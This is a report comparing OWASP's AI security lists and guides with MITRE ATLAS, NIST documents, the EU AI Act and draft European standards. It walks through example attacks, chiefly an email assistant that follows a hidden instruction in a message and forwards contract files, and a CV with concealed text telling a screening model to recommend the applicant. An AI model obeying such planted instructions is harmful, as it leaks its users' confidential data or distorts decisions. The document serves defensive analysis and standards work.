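# How OWASP's AI Security Projects Relate to Other AI Security Frameworks

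## What does OWASP publish on AI security, and how do its projects differ?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community, run mostly by volunteers, that publishes free guidance and tools for making software secure. The OWASP Foundation, a US non-profit, supports it. Software developers know OWASP best for the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks in web applications. Since 2022 OWASP has also published on AI security, as have government agencies, standards bodies and industry groups. A company that follows several of them needs to know how their documents relate to each other.

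OWASP's work connects to that of other organisations in three ways. It publishes mappings, which explicitly link an item in one document to an item in another. Its volunteers write text for official standards. It also partners with other organisations or has seats in their working groups. These links differ considerably in weight, because OWASP can publish a mapping on its own, while the text it offers for a standard needs the standards committee's approval.

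The AI work itself comes from several OWASP projects with different leaders, scopes and habits of publication, and it is easy to confuse them.

### The GenAI Security Project

The best-known project began as a single list. In the spring of 2023 Steve Wilson, a software executive, was collecting research on the security of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Wilson recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that he gave ChatGPT a few examples from OWASP's web application list and asked it for a draft in the same format. He found the result interesting enough to send to Jeff Williams, an OWASP founder. OWASP launched the project that May. In the introduction to the first list, OWASP wrote that companies were putting language models into products faster than anyone was working out how to secure them, and that developers had only scattered material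 to go on.

OWASP published other documents in 2024, including a governance checklist for security chiefs and a guide to deepfake incidents. OWASP (2025) announced on March 27 that the whole effort would become the GenAI Security Project, with the Top 10 as one initiative inside it. The project also became an OWASP flagship, a status that requires a vote by OWASP's global board and a finding that the project is mature, active and strategic. At the time, it had over 600 contributing experts. By September 2026, OWASP (2026) counted more than 30,000 members, but these are LinkedIn members, so the number is a better measure of the project's audience than of how many people contribute to it.

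The current LLM Top 10 is dated August 3 (OWASP, 2026). This report calls OWASP's numbered risks "entries". Each entry in the list has an explanation, attack scenarios and countermeasures. The table lists the ten entries with their 2025 ranks, following the comparison in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| 2026 entry | What goes wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, typed directly or hidden in material the model reads | 1 |
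| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | The system exposes confidential or personal data | 2 |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, so a bad output becomes a damaging action | 6 |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | An attacker tampers with a model, dataset or add-on from a third party | 3 |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself | 4 |
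| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Unlimited use runs up costs, blocks the service or lets an attacker clone the model | 10 |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Believable but wrong output drives a decision or an automated action | 9 |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract instructions, tool descriptions or other text meant only for the model | 7, as System Prompt Leakage |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | An attacker poisons or reads the searchable store from which the model retrieves documents | 8 |
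| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Other software acts on the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Only the first two entries kept their numbers. "LLM03" was Supply Chain in 2025 and is now Excessive Agency, so a mapping that cites an entry by number is ambiguous unless it also gives the year.

The ranking method also changed: earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgment, while for 2026 the project checked their vote against a record of actual failures. OWASP mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents" in its press release. ReversingLabs, a software security company that drew on the list and on comments from Wilson, reports that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The project then built classifiers to process the records, and 6,639 of them, about 86%, had enough detail to categorize. Invicti gives the same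 two counts.

The vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the votes of hundreds of practitioners, but they did want the data to be able to move an entry when it differed widely from the vote.

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). It stayed first on the list. The project says the gap exists because security teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the incident counts can't confirm it, because they would look much the same if injection caused less damage than practitioners fear. Misinformation ranked near the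 bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, yet it rose only from ninth to seventh. The order of the list still mostly reflects expert opinion, with some correction from the incident data.

The project has a separate list, the Agentic Top 10, for AI agents, which are models that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and carry out several steps on their own. It appeared on December 9, 2025, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* gives goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents as examples. According to Invicti, the 2026 LLM list applies the LLM Top 10 to models that serve as a component in an application and the Agentic Top 10 to models that act, and many deployments need both.

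### The AI Exchange

The AI Exchange is older than the LLM list. Rob van der Veer, now Chief AI Officer at the Software Improvement Group, founded it in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide", and it took its present name a year later. Like the GenAI Security Project, it became an OWASP flagship project in March 2025, and the two remain separate. The Exchange maintains a single guide of over 300 pages, while the GenAI Security Project publishes a growing collection of documents.

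The guide's scope is also much wider. In its opening chapter, *AI Security Overview*, "AI" includes language models, linear regression, rule-based expert systems and even lookup tables built from statistics. The guide also has a chapter on privacy.

The Exchange sorts threats by where the attack takes place:

- Input threats reach the model through what people or other systems feed it. Prompt injection belongs here, and so does evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it.
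- Development-time threats strike before the model goes into use, through the training data, the engineering environment or the suppliers. Data poisoning is the usual example.
- Runtime conventional security threats are attacks on the live system of the kind any software faces, such as a break-in that leaks what users have typed.

Model theft, for example, appears in three parts of the Exchange, as OWASP explained on an earlier version of the site. A thief can copy the model's parameters (the learned numbers that make it work) from the live system, take them from the developers' environment, or rebuild the model by querying it many times and studying the answers. The owner's loss is the same each time, but the controls (measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack) differ. The LLM Top 10's Unbounded Consumption entry instead groups service outages, excessive bills and cloned models because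 they share a cause, the lack of limits on use. One Top 10 entry can therefore correspond to several parts of the Exchange.

Readers are meant to start with their own system, using the guide's questions to narrow down which threats apply and then following each threat to its controls. A company that rents a model can leave running it to the supplier, but still has to secure its own prompts, its retrieved data and the permissions of any tools the model can use. A company that trains a model also has to protect the training data and the systems that handle it.

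More than 170 authors continuously edit the Exchange in a public repository, rather than publishing it in editions. This keeps it current but makes it awkward to cite, because a passage can change after someone has quoted or mapped it, whereas the 2026 LLM Top 10 is a fixed text. The Exchange also has an unusual licence, CC0, which lets anyone copy any part without permission or credit. This suits a project that contributes text to European and international standards.

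In its overview of OWASP's AI work, the Exchange team describes a top ten as "more for awareness" and the LLM list as intentionally incomplete. Its example of an omission is "the security of prompts", although the list ranks prompt injection first and hidden prompts eighth. The phrase probably refers to the confidentiality of what users send to a model, which the Exchange treats as a separate runtime threat, but even that overlaps with the list's entry on Sensitive Information Disclosure.

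OWASP says the GenAI Security Project's Top 10 initiative exists to identify, document and raise awareness of the most critical risks, so the project and the Exchange team agree that the list is a selection. In the project's charter, OWASP goes a little further and calls the list "a structured framework" for understanding those risks. The list also contains countermeasures, and the project publishes longer guides, so "awareness" describes only part of its work. The Exchange team's claim that its own guide is "effectively and informally" the standard in AI security calls for similar caution, because formal standards come from bodies such as ISO.

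The OWASP AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a checklist of technical requirements for audits, with three levels of strictness. Neither flagship project is built for auditing.

### The Machine Learning Security Top 10

OWASP has one more ranked list, for machine learning in general: spam filters, face recognition, credit scoring and the like. An earlier OWASP project had planned a yearly list of the top five machine learning risks. The later one settled on ten, which OWASP (2023) set out in draft version 0.3:

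- ML01 Input Manipulation Attack: altering an input to mislead the model.
- ML02 Data Poisoning Attack: tampering with the training data.
- ML03 Model Inversion Attack: reverse-engineering the model to extract information from it.
- ML04 Membership Inference Attack: finding out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- ML05 Model Theft: gaining access to the model's parameters.
- ML06 AI Supply Chain Attacks: modifying or replacing a library, model or dataset that the system uses.
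- ML07 Transfer Learning Attack: training a model on one task, then adapting it to another so that it misbehaves there.
- ML08 Model Skewing: shifting the distribution of the training data, for example with false feedback.
- ML09 Output Integrity Attack: changing the model's output to cause harm.
- ML10 Model Poisoning: tampering with the model's parameters.

The draft is rough in places. In its formal description of ML04, the attacker manipulates the training data, which is a different attack. The example beneath it correctly shows someone querying a model to learn whether a person's financial record was in the training set.

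Version 0.3 had three lead authors: Shain Singh, Sagar Bhure and Rob van der Veer, who also founded the AI Exchange. The Japanese translation of OWASP's leaders' page, *リーダー*, lists Ben Kereopa-Yorke instead of van der Veer.

The list is best treated as a dormant draft that OWASP has never formally withdrawn. On the project's page, OWASP says the draft "is being modified frequently", but the dates suggest otherwise. Version 0.3 is from 2023, and Singh last edited the front page of the project's wiki, where OWASP (2023) also calls the list a draft, on August 24 of that year. One wiki page is weak evidence by itself, but the project also carries OWASP's "Incubator" label, the rank for young projects, while two newer AI projects have become flagships.

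The list still covers attacks that the LLM Top 10 does not. In one of OWASP's scenarios for ML01, an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture of a cat so that an image classifier labels it a dog. In another, the attacker alters network traffic so that a model trained to detect intrusions lets it through. Prompt injection also uses malicious input, but it works because a language model cannot reliably separate the instructions it should obey from the text it should only read. The cat picture contains no instructions, and none of the ten LLM entries covers misleading a classifier in this way.

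ML05 overlaps more with the LLM list, which covers model cloning under Unbounded Consumption. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's countermeasures include limits on requests. In the ML05 scenario, a competitor disassembles the program's code, or obtains the training data and algorithm, and rebuilds the model. Limiting requests would not prevent this. The controls in the draft are encryption, strict access control and watermarks that help trace a stolen copy. Someone protecting an image classifier today would do better to start from the AI Exchange, which covers both kinds of attack and is still changing.

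### The outside frameworks

The organisations that OWASP's projects link to produce quite different kinds of document:

- MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process for managing AI risks inside an organisation, and a separate taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.
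- The EU AI Act is a law, with binding duties for companies that supply or use certain AI systems in the European Union.
- The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit for cloud security, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a set of controls that organisations can adopt and check themselves against.
- The Coalition for Secure AI, an alliance of technology companies and other organisations, writes industry guidance on building and running AI systems securely.

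## How do the OWASP lists map to MITRE ATLAS and the NIST documents?

OWASP maps its entries to MITRE ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework mainly in the 2026 LLM Top 10 and a separate dataset, the Crosswalk. The mappings are useful for finding an attack technique or management task related to a risk, but they are less exact than their codes make them appear and go out of date quickly.

### MITRE ATLAS

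MITRE organises ATLAS around the steps of an attack. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given step, such as gaining access to a model or getting stolen data out. A technique is a way of achieving it, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS had 16 tactics in February 2026, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. Every item has a code. For example, AML.TA0000 is the tactic AI Model Access, and AML.T0051 is the technique LLM Prompt Injection. Codes for mitigations, which are defensive measures, begin with AML.M.

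The prompt injection page is typical. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, lists the technique under the tactic Execution. It includes direct (typed) and indirect (hidden) injection, as well as triggered injection, which a user's action or a system event sets off. One suggested mitigation is AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), which means recording the system's inputs and outputs.

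The same page marks prompt injection as "realized", MITRE's maturity label for a technique that attackers have used in real attacks. MITRE recently added a filter that sorts techniques by this label. Unlike an OWASP rank, which compares ten risks with each other, the ATLAS label describes a single technique and doesn't show how often attackers use it.

Much of the new material in ATLAS comes from companies that work with MITRE. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 of them for the latest phase, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. OWASP is not on that list. OWASP's links from its entries to ATLAS techniques are its own interpretation and don't bind MITRE.

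### The three NIST documents

"Mapped to NIST" is an ambiguous claim, because NIST has at least three documents that matter here and they do different jobs.

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), from January 2023, is about how an organisation runs its AI work. It has four functions:

- Govern sets policies, responsibilities and the organisation's tolerance for risk.
- Map establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
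- Measure assesses those risks and tracks them.
- Manage decides which risks to treat first and how to respond.

NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome the organisation should achieve. Under Measure 2.7, for example, the organisation should evaluate the system's security and resilience and document the findings. The framework leaves the choice of tests to the organisation. It also covers fairness, privacy, safety and other concerns besides security. NIST published the framework months before OWASP started the LLM project, so it can't refer to the LLM list.

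The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) followed in July 2024. It applies the same framework to generative models, lists twelve risks, including information security, and suggests actions for the subcategories. Action MS-2.7-007, under Measure 2.7, recommends red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and includes prompt injection among the attacks to try. This is about as close as NIST's risk documents come to the detail of an OWASP entry.

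AI 100-2 is NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. The 2025 edition separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, then sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output or extract private information. For generative systems, NIST adds misuse, such as getting around a model's safety restrictions. Capabilities include changing the training data, querying the model and editing a document that the model will later read. Knowledge ranges from a full view of the model's internals ("white-box") to none ("black-box").

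Of the three, AI 100-2 is the closest in subject to OWASP's lists. NIST also devotes a large part of it to attacks on predictive systems, including evasion attacks like the altered cat picture in the old Machine Learning Security Top 10.

### Where OWASP publishes its mappings

The 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10 had only short pointers to other frameworks, at the end of entries under the heading "Related Frameworks and Taxonomies". The prompt injection entry listed three ATLAS codes, for direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking, with no explanation of how each related to the entry.

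OWASP expanded its mappings in 2026. It says the new edition maps to NIST, MITRE ATLAS, CWE (the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software and hardware flaws) and its own Agentic Top 10. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the project, counts nine external frameworks and taxonomies. One of them is ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, on which MITRE modelled ATLAS. Links to CWE and ATT&CK are helpful because many security teams already sort their findings by those codes.

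OWASP's much larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), dated September 1, links 51 entries from four OWASP lists to controls in 25 frameworks. An earlier version, 2.0.0 from April 2026, shows more clearly how the Crosswalk works. It covered 41 entries from three lists: the LLM Top 10, the Agentic Top 10 and a list of 21 data security risks coded DSGAI01 to DSGAI21. The accompanying description, OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, says the Crosswalk was created and is led by Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who also leads OWASP's work on data security for generative AI.

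The fourth list therefore adds ten entries, if the other three have kept their length. OWASP doesn't name it in the September announcement, so identifying it is a guess based on the number of entries. The most likely candidate is the OWASP MCP Top 10, which has ten entries and covers risks in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. A personal guide, *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, also presents it as the natural companion to the LLM and agentic lists.

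The April version had 67 files, one for each pairing of a list with a framework. For example, a reader could open the file for the LLM list and ATLAS and look up each entry. The data was also machine-readable, and scripts used it to report which risks a given framework leaves uncovered. The NIST material included the AI RMF, the general Cybersecurity Framework, and guides to secure software development and to industrial control systems. Neither AI 600-1 nor AI 100-2 had its own file.

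Oddly, the Crosswalk has no file for AI 100-2, which is close to the OWASP lists. A plausible reason is that OWASP built the Crosswalk for people who have to show that they meet a set of requirements, and nobody certifies a company against a taxonomy of attacks. According to the April description, the Crosswalk gives compliance officers a gap report and auditors an export for their software. Readers can often match the lists to AI 100-2 by name, since NIST and OWASP both use the term "prompt injection" and both distinguish the direct form from the indirect one.

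In May 2026, OWASP also released a smaller, two-way mapping between the Agentic Top 10 and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity and the containment of running agents. The project's quarterly reviews of real exploits also map incidents to OWASP's lists. The review for the third quarter of 2026 assigned each case to entries in both the LLM and the agentic list.

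### One attack in five documents

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that can read messages, open files and send replies. An attacker sends an employee a message containing a hidden instruction to find the contract files and forward them to an outside address. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. The assistant reads the message, follows the instruction and sends the files.

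| Document | Where the attack falls | Who would use it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10 (2026) | LLM01 Prompt Injection, LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure, LLM03 Excessive Agency | A developer, to find the weaknesses to fix |
| Agentic Top 10 | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack, ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | A developer whose system acts without approval at each step |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001 LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, then AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | A tester or incident responder, to retrace the attack |
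| NIST AI 100-2 | NISTAML.015 Indirect Prompt Injection, with a privacy compromise as the goal | A researcher, to compare it with other attacks and known defences |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | Measure 2.7, with suggested action MS-2.7-007 | A risk manager, to check that someone has tested for this |

This attack falls under three entries in the LLM list. The assistant treated text in a message as a command (LLM01), it could send files to strangers without asking anyone (LLM03), and as a result confidential contracts left the company (LLM02). A developer who works only on the first problem will add filters that catch some hidden instructions and miss others. Requiring the employee's approval before the assistant sends a file outside the company addresses the second problem, and it would have stopped this attack even though the injection succeeded.

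ATLAS splits the same event into two steps, first the injection and then the misuse of the email tool to get the data out. Each step is a separate technique with a separate tactic. This suits people writing tests or reading logs, because each step leaves its own trace. AI 100-2 focuses on what the attacker had to control. This attacker never touched the model or its training data and only had to place text where the assistant would read it, which NIST treats as a separate capability.

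The risk framework is the least specific to the event. Its Measure 2.7 applies to the email assistant, and equally to a stolen model, a poisoned dataset or a service outage. Following the links back from Measure 2.7 would lead to most of the LLM Top 10.

So the links are many-to-many, because one attack falls under several entries and one technique or control applies to many. For example, RAND, a US research organisation, links a single control, continuous monitoring for unusual inputs and outputs, to two entries in the LLM list and two in the Machine Learning Security Top 10. A finding's code therefore gives only a short list of candidates in another document, and someone who knows the system has to choose among them.

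### How far to trust the mappings

When a risk is mapped to a broad requirement, meeting the requirement may not remove the risk. OWASP describes each Crosswalk file as showing which controls in a framework "address" a vulnerability. But the email company could fully satisfy Measure 2.7 by testing the assistant, finding that hidden instructions work and recording the result, and the assistant would still forward the contracts. The same caution applies to the Crosswalk's web tool, which in April invited users to select the frameworks they implement and see their gaps within a minute. If the tool shows a risk as covered, the framework contains a relevant control, but the company may not have applied that control to its language model.

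Some links are also questionable. The April description of the Crosswalk presents "autonomy policy anchoring in GV-1.7" as the main feature of its mapping from the agentic list to the AI RMF. But Govern 1.7 is about decommissioning AI systems safely and offers little guidance on how much freedom to give an agent. One can connect the two, since a company must be able to shut an agent down, but NIST deals with human oversight more directly in Govern 3.2 and Map 3.5.

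Mappings from outside OWASP contain errors too. *Metadata Mappings*, an unofficial copy of mapping notes from the Coalition for Secure AI, explains the code MS as "Manage", but NIST uses MS for Measure and MG for Manage. The notes also link the cleaning of training data to MS-2.7 and MS-2.8, described as "data quality and provenance management". In NIST's framework, MS-2.7 deals with security and resilience, and MS-2.8 with transparency and accountability. A reader who relied on the notes would look for Manage 2.7, which doesn't exist. The copy may differ from the Coalition's current text, but such errors are easy to make when people fill in hundreds of cells, and automated checks rarely catch them. The Crosswalk's validation script, for instance, checks sections, links and counts, but wouldn't detect a working link that leads to the wrong subcategory.

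Competent people can also map the same risk differently. Two personal guides map prompt injection to ATLAS, and both choose AML.T0051, the technique with the same name. *Framework Mapping and Comparison* adds AML.T0043, which covers crafting adversarial data, while the *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* adds AML.T0068, which covers disguising a prompt to get it past filters. Both additions are defensible. Two guides are too few to measure how often mappers agree, but as one would expect, these two agree where OWASP and ATLAS share a name and reflect personal judgment beyond that. The *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* notes that it maps whole groups of threats and derives some of the finer links from keywords.

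The Coalition's notes list several risks that have no direct counterpart in ATLAS, such as training on data without authorisation and handling more data than necessary. These are policy failures with no attacker, and ATLAS is a catalogue of what attackers do. Misinformation in the LLM Top 10 is also hard to map, because a model that invents a refund policy can cost a company money without anyone attacking it. A mapper must either leave the ATLAS cell empty, which would be more useful to the reader, or fill it with a technique that fits only deliberate cases.

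Forrester, an analyst firm, compared its 39 security controls for AI agents with five outside frameworks: the AI RMF, the EU AI Act, the LLM Top 10, ATLAS and the ISO standard for AI management. It found that 80% of the controls map to at least four of the frameworks, and 15 map to all five. The frameworks evidently overlap a lot, but more than half of the controls have no counterpart in at least one of them. Forrester both wrote the controls and judged the matches, so the figures reflect its own reading of the frameworks and aren't independent evidence that the matches are right. The firm cautions that frameworks often use the same words in different contexts.

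The most predictable problem with the mappings is that they go out of date. MITRE has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, and Cunningham and Dotter report that the phase of work that ended in April 2026 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over ten mitigations and over 20 case studies. Version 5.4.0, the current release in February, added techniques such as publishing a poisoned tool for agents to pick up. By the summer the version numbering had changed, and the data file from MITRE ATLAS (2026) is labeled 2026.07. The mappings in the LLM Top 10 are fixed until the next edition. They may stay correct for years, but they can't include techniques that MITRE adds in the meantime. The Crosswalk is easier to keep current because its maintainers can update it at any time and had set up a weekly automatic check for changes in the source documents.

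OWASP's renumbering is a bigger problem because it can make a correct link wrong. RAND's mapping cites "LLM04: Model Denial of Service" and "LLM06: Sensitive Information Disclosure", which are codes from the first edition. LLM06 became Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. RAND included the names, so a careful reader can still work out which risks it meant. It added a year to the codes from OWASP's API list, such as "API2:2023", but not to the LLM codes.

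The April version of the Crosswalk used the 2025 numbers throughout, and some of its tables gave only the bare code. One table links LLM07 to the stage of an attack in which the intruder gathers information. In the 2025 list, LLM07 was System Prompt Leakage, which fits because an intruder would look for hidden instructions. In the 2026 list, LLM07 is Misinformation. Anyone who copied that table into an internal policy before August now has a wrong reference, and no software will flag it because LLM07 is still a valid code.

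## How does OWASP's work reach the EU AI Act and ISO standards?

OWASP can map its lists to the EU AI Act, but a mapping has no legal effect. To influence what the law requires in practice, OWASP has to get its text into an official standard. It does this through the AI Exchange, whose volunteers have contributed to prEN 18282, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, and to ISO/IEC 27090, an international one published in October 2026.

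### The legal route

Article 15(5) of the AI Act sets the cybersecurity rule for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applications, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An ordinary email assistant would probably not be high-risk.

A high-risk system must withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, its provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things:

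- Data poisoning: tampering with the training data.
- Model poisoning: tampering with pre-trained components used in training.
- Adversarial examples, or model evasion: inputs designed to make the model err.
- Confidentiality attacks: extracting secrets, such as training data or the model itself.
- Model flaws: weaknesses in the model that an attacker can exploit.

The Act doesn't explain how to do any of this. The detail is supposed to come from a harmonised standard, which takes five steps:

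1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, in May 2023 and updated the request in June 2025.
2. A committee drafts it. CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, whose Working Group 5 handles cybersecurity.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, in a stage called the enquiry. Normally they vote again on the revised text.
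4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
5. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Parliament and member states can still object after the citation, and the European Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

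No OWASP list has gone through these steps, so following the LLM Top 10 or the Agentic Top 10 gives no presumption of conformity, and neither does following the AI Exchange. A company can use them to find risks and choose measures, but it must still show separately that the result satisfies Article 15.

Companies have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records that ministers adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on June 29, 2026. Article 15 now applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, lists the late standards as one reason for the delay. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

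The Act covers general-purpose models, including large language models, in a separate chapter, and the Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026. The cybersecurity standard will therefore matter to most users of the LLM Top 10 only if they build a language model into a high-risk system.

### OWASP's liaison with CEN and CENELEC

OWASP's text reached the European committee before OWASP had any formal status there. Rob van der Veer, the founder of the AI Exchange, sat in Working Group 5 as a representative of the Netherlands and brought the Exchange's material with him. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2024) explained that OWASP's involvement depended entirely on one person and that some participants questioned its standing because it was not an official standards body.

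OWASP applied for a liaison in January 2024, and the national members approved it in a six-week vote. At the start of July, van der Veer was still waiting for CEN and CENELEC to confirm that they had received OWASP's signature. OWASP pays about $700 a year for each working group it joins. In return, it can read the group's documents, contribute text and attend meetings, but it has no national vote.

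The message gives two main reasons for wanting the liaison: the committee needed outside experts on a difficult subject, and the role would be good publicity for OWASP. Van der Veer also expected the committee to stop seeing the material as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing" and to treat it as official input. Other OWASP experts could now attend in his place.

Publicity also mattered to OWASP in 2025. *OWASP's role in standardization* (Van der Veer, 2025) proposed a press campaign on the theme that OWASP's practitioners keep standards practical and fair, and several board members welcomed the idea. These messages are good evidence of how the liaison came about, but they are also an internal pitch, and the same enthusiasm may affect OWASP's public claims about its influence.

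One of those claims is that "the EU member states" elected van der Veer co-editor of the AI Act work. This is loosely worded, because the members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards organisations, not governments, and they come from 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The role is still significant because an editor works directly on the wording and on the comments that others submit, although the national bodies decide whether to accept the result.

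### What happened to the 70 pages?

OWASP says on the Exchange's website that it contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282 and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090. It doesn't say how many of those pages the committees kept.

OWASP may well have submitted 70 pages, but the committee must have cut or condensed them for the European draft. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, lists the May 2026 version at 57 pages, including the contents, definitions, annexes and bibliography. The clause on measures against attacks, where the Exchange's material would be most useful, takes up only about 12 pages.

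The draft also went through a long revision. In February 2025, van der Veer told the board that the working group had approved the security text and that it had gone to the Commission and EU countries for consultation on February 7. The Commission confirms that it reviewed all the draft AI Act standards that month. The public enquiry began 15 months later, so the approved text may have changed considerably by then.

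CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) takes its definition of data poisoning, with small changes, from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. CEN-CENELEC credits the same source for its definition of model theft. OWASP contributed to ISO/IEC 27090, so its wording could have entered the European draft this way, but the credit doesn't show who wrote the ISO definitions.

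The term "model input theft", which means getting unauthorised access to what people feed into a model, is a weaker clue. The Exchange also treats leaked input as a separate threat, but two groups of security experts could easily arrive at that category independently.

The draft takes its main structure from the AI Act, which lists the five classes of attack. BSI, the British standards body, published a proposal for the standard that cites the Commission's request and the March 2024 text of the Act as its basis.

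OWASP clearly took part in the drafting, but outsiders can't measure how much of its text remains, even by comparing the documents line by line. The Exchange's licence lets a committee copy passages without credit, so a missing acknowledgement is weak evidence that nothing was copied. OWASP is also adding its research for the European standard to the Exchange, so a matching passage may have appeared in the standard first.

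### What the draft standard requires

Under the draft, a provider describes the system and where it will run, identifies its weaknesses and the threats to it, and decides which risks are relevant. The provider then chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The tests cover poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality, and include red-teaming.

For each of the five classes, the draft sets out the five types of measure named in the Act. Suppose an attacker adds false records to the training data of a system that screens job applications. The company could prevent this by restricting who can edit the data, and detect it by looking for unusual records. It could respond by suspending the system, and resolve the problem by removing the records and retraining. The fifth type, "control", means limiting the damage, for example by having a person review every rejection. In OWASP's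 documents, the word has a broader meaning and covers any countermeasure.

Generative AI gets much less space. Its clause begins on page 35 and the next on page 36, so it can't be much longer than a page. It also lacks the breakdown into five types of measure given for the other classes. The LLM Top 10 and the AI Exchange are therefore likely to remain useful for systems built on language models even after the standard comes out.

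The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves ordinary cybersecurity to other standards. It also lets a provider replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. That flexibility makes sense while defences are immature, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever checks the documentation.

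### The LLM Top 10 beside the Act's attack classes

The comparison below is unofficial. It matches the 2026 entries to the definitions in the May draft, and some matches could change in a later version of the standard.

| LLM Top 10 entry | Closest class in the Act | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Model evasion | Poor: the attack works through instructions, and the draft defines it separately |
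| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidentiality attacks | Good if an attacker extracts the data; accidental leaks fall outside |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Model flaws | Poor: the weakness is usually in the permissions around the model |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | Data poisoning, model poisoning | Good for tampered models and data; ordinary software flaws fall outside |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Data poisoning, model poisoning | Good |
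| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Confidentiality attacks | Good for cloned models only; runaway costs and outages have no clear class |
| LLM07 Misinformation | None | Outside, unless an attacker causes the false output |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Confidentiality attacks | Good: the draft's definition mentions system prompts |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Data poisoning, confidentiality attacks | Good: the draft counts poisoned retrieval data as data poisoning |
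| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | None | Mostly outside: the fault is in the software that receives the output |

Prompt injection is the most important of the risks that fit poorly, because it is first on OWASP's list. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV instructing the screening model to recommend them. This input is designed to make the model err, so it arguably falls under the Act's wording on evasion. It also meets the draft's broad definition of model evasion, in which an attacker alters the correct behaviour of a system on particular inputs.

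But it doesn't meet the draft's definition of an adversarial example, which is an input with a *small perturbation*, such as noise added to a picture, because the hidden line is a readable instruction. Training an image classifier on altered pictures can make it harder to fool, but a company worried about hidden instructions also needs to separate trusted from untrusted text and limit what the model can do. CEN-CENELEC evidently saw the problem, since the draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection. The short generative AI clause is the natural place for measures against both.

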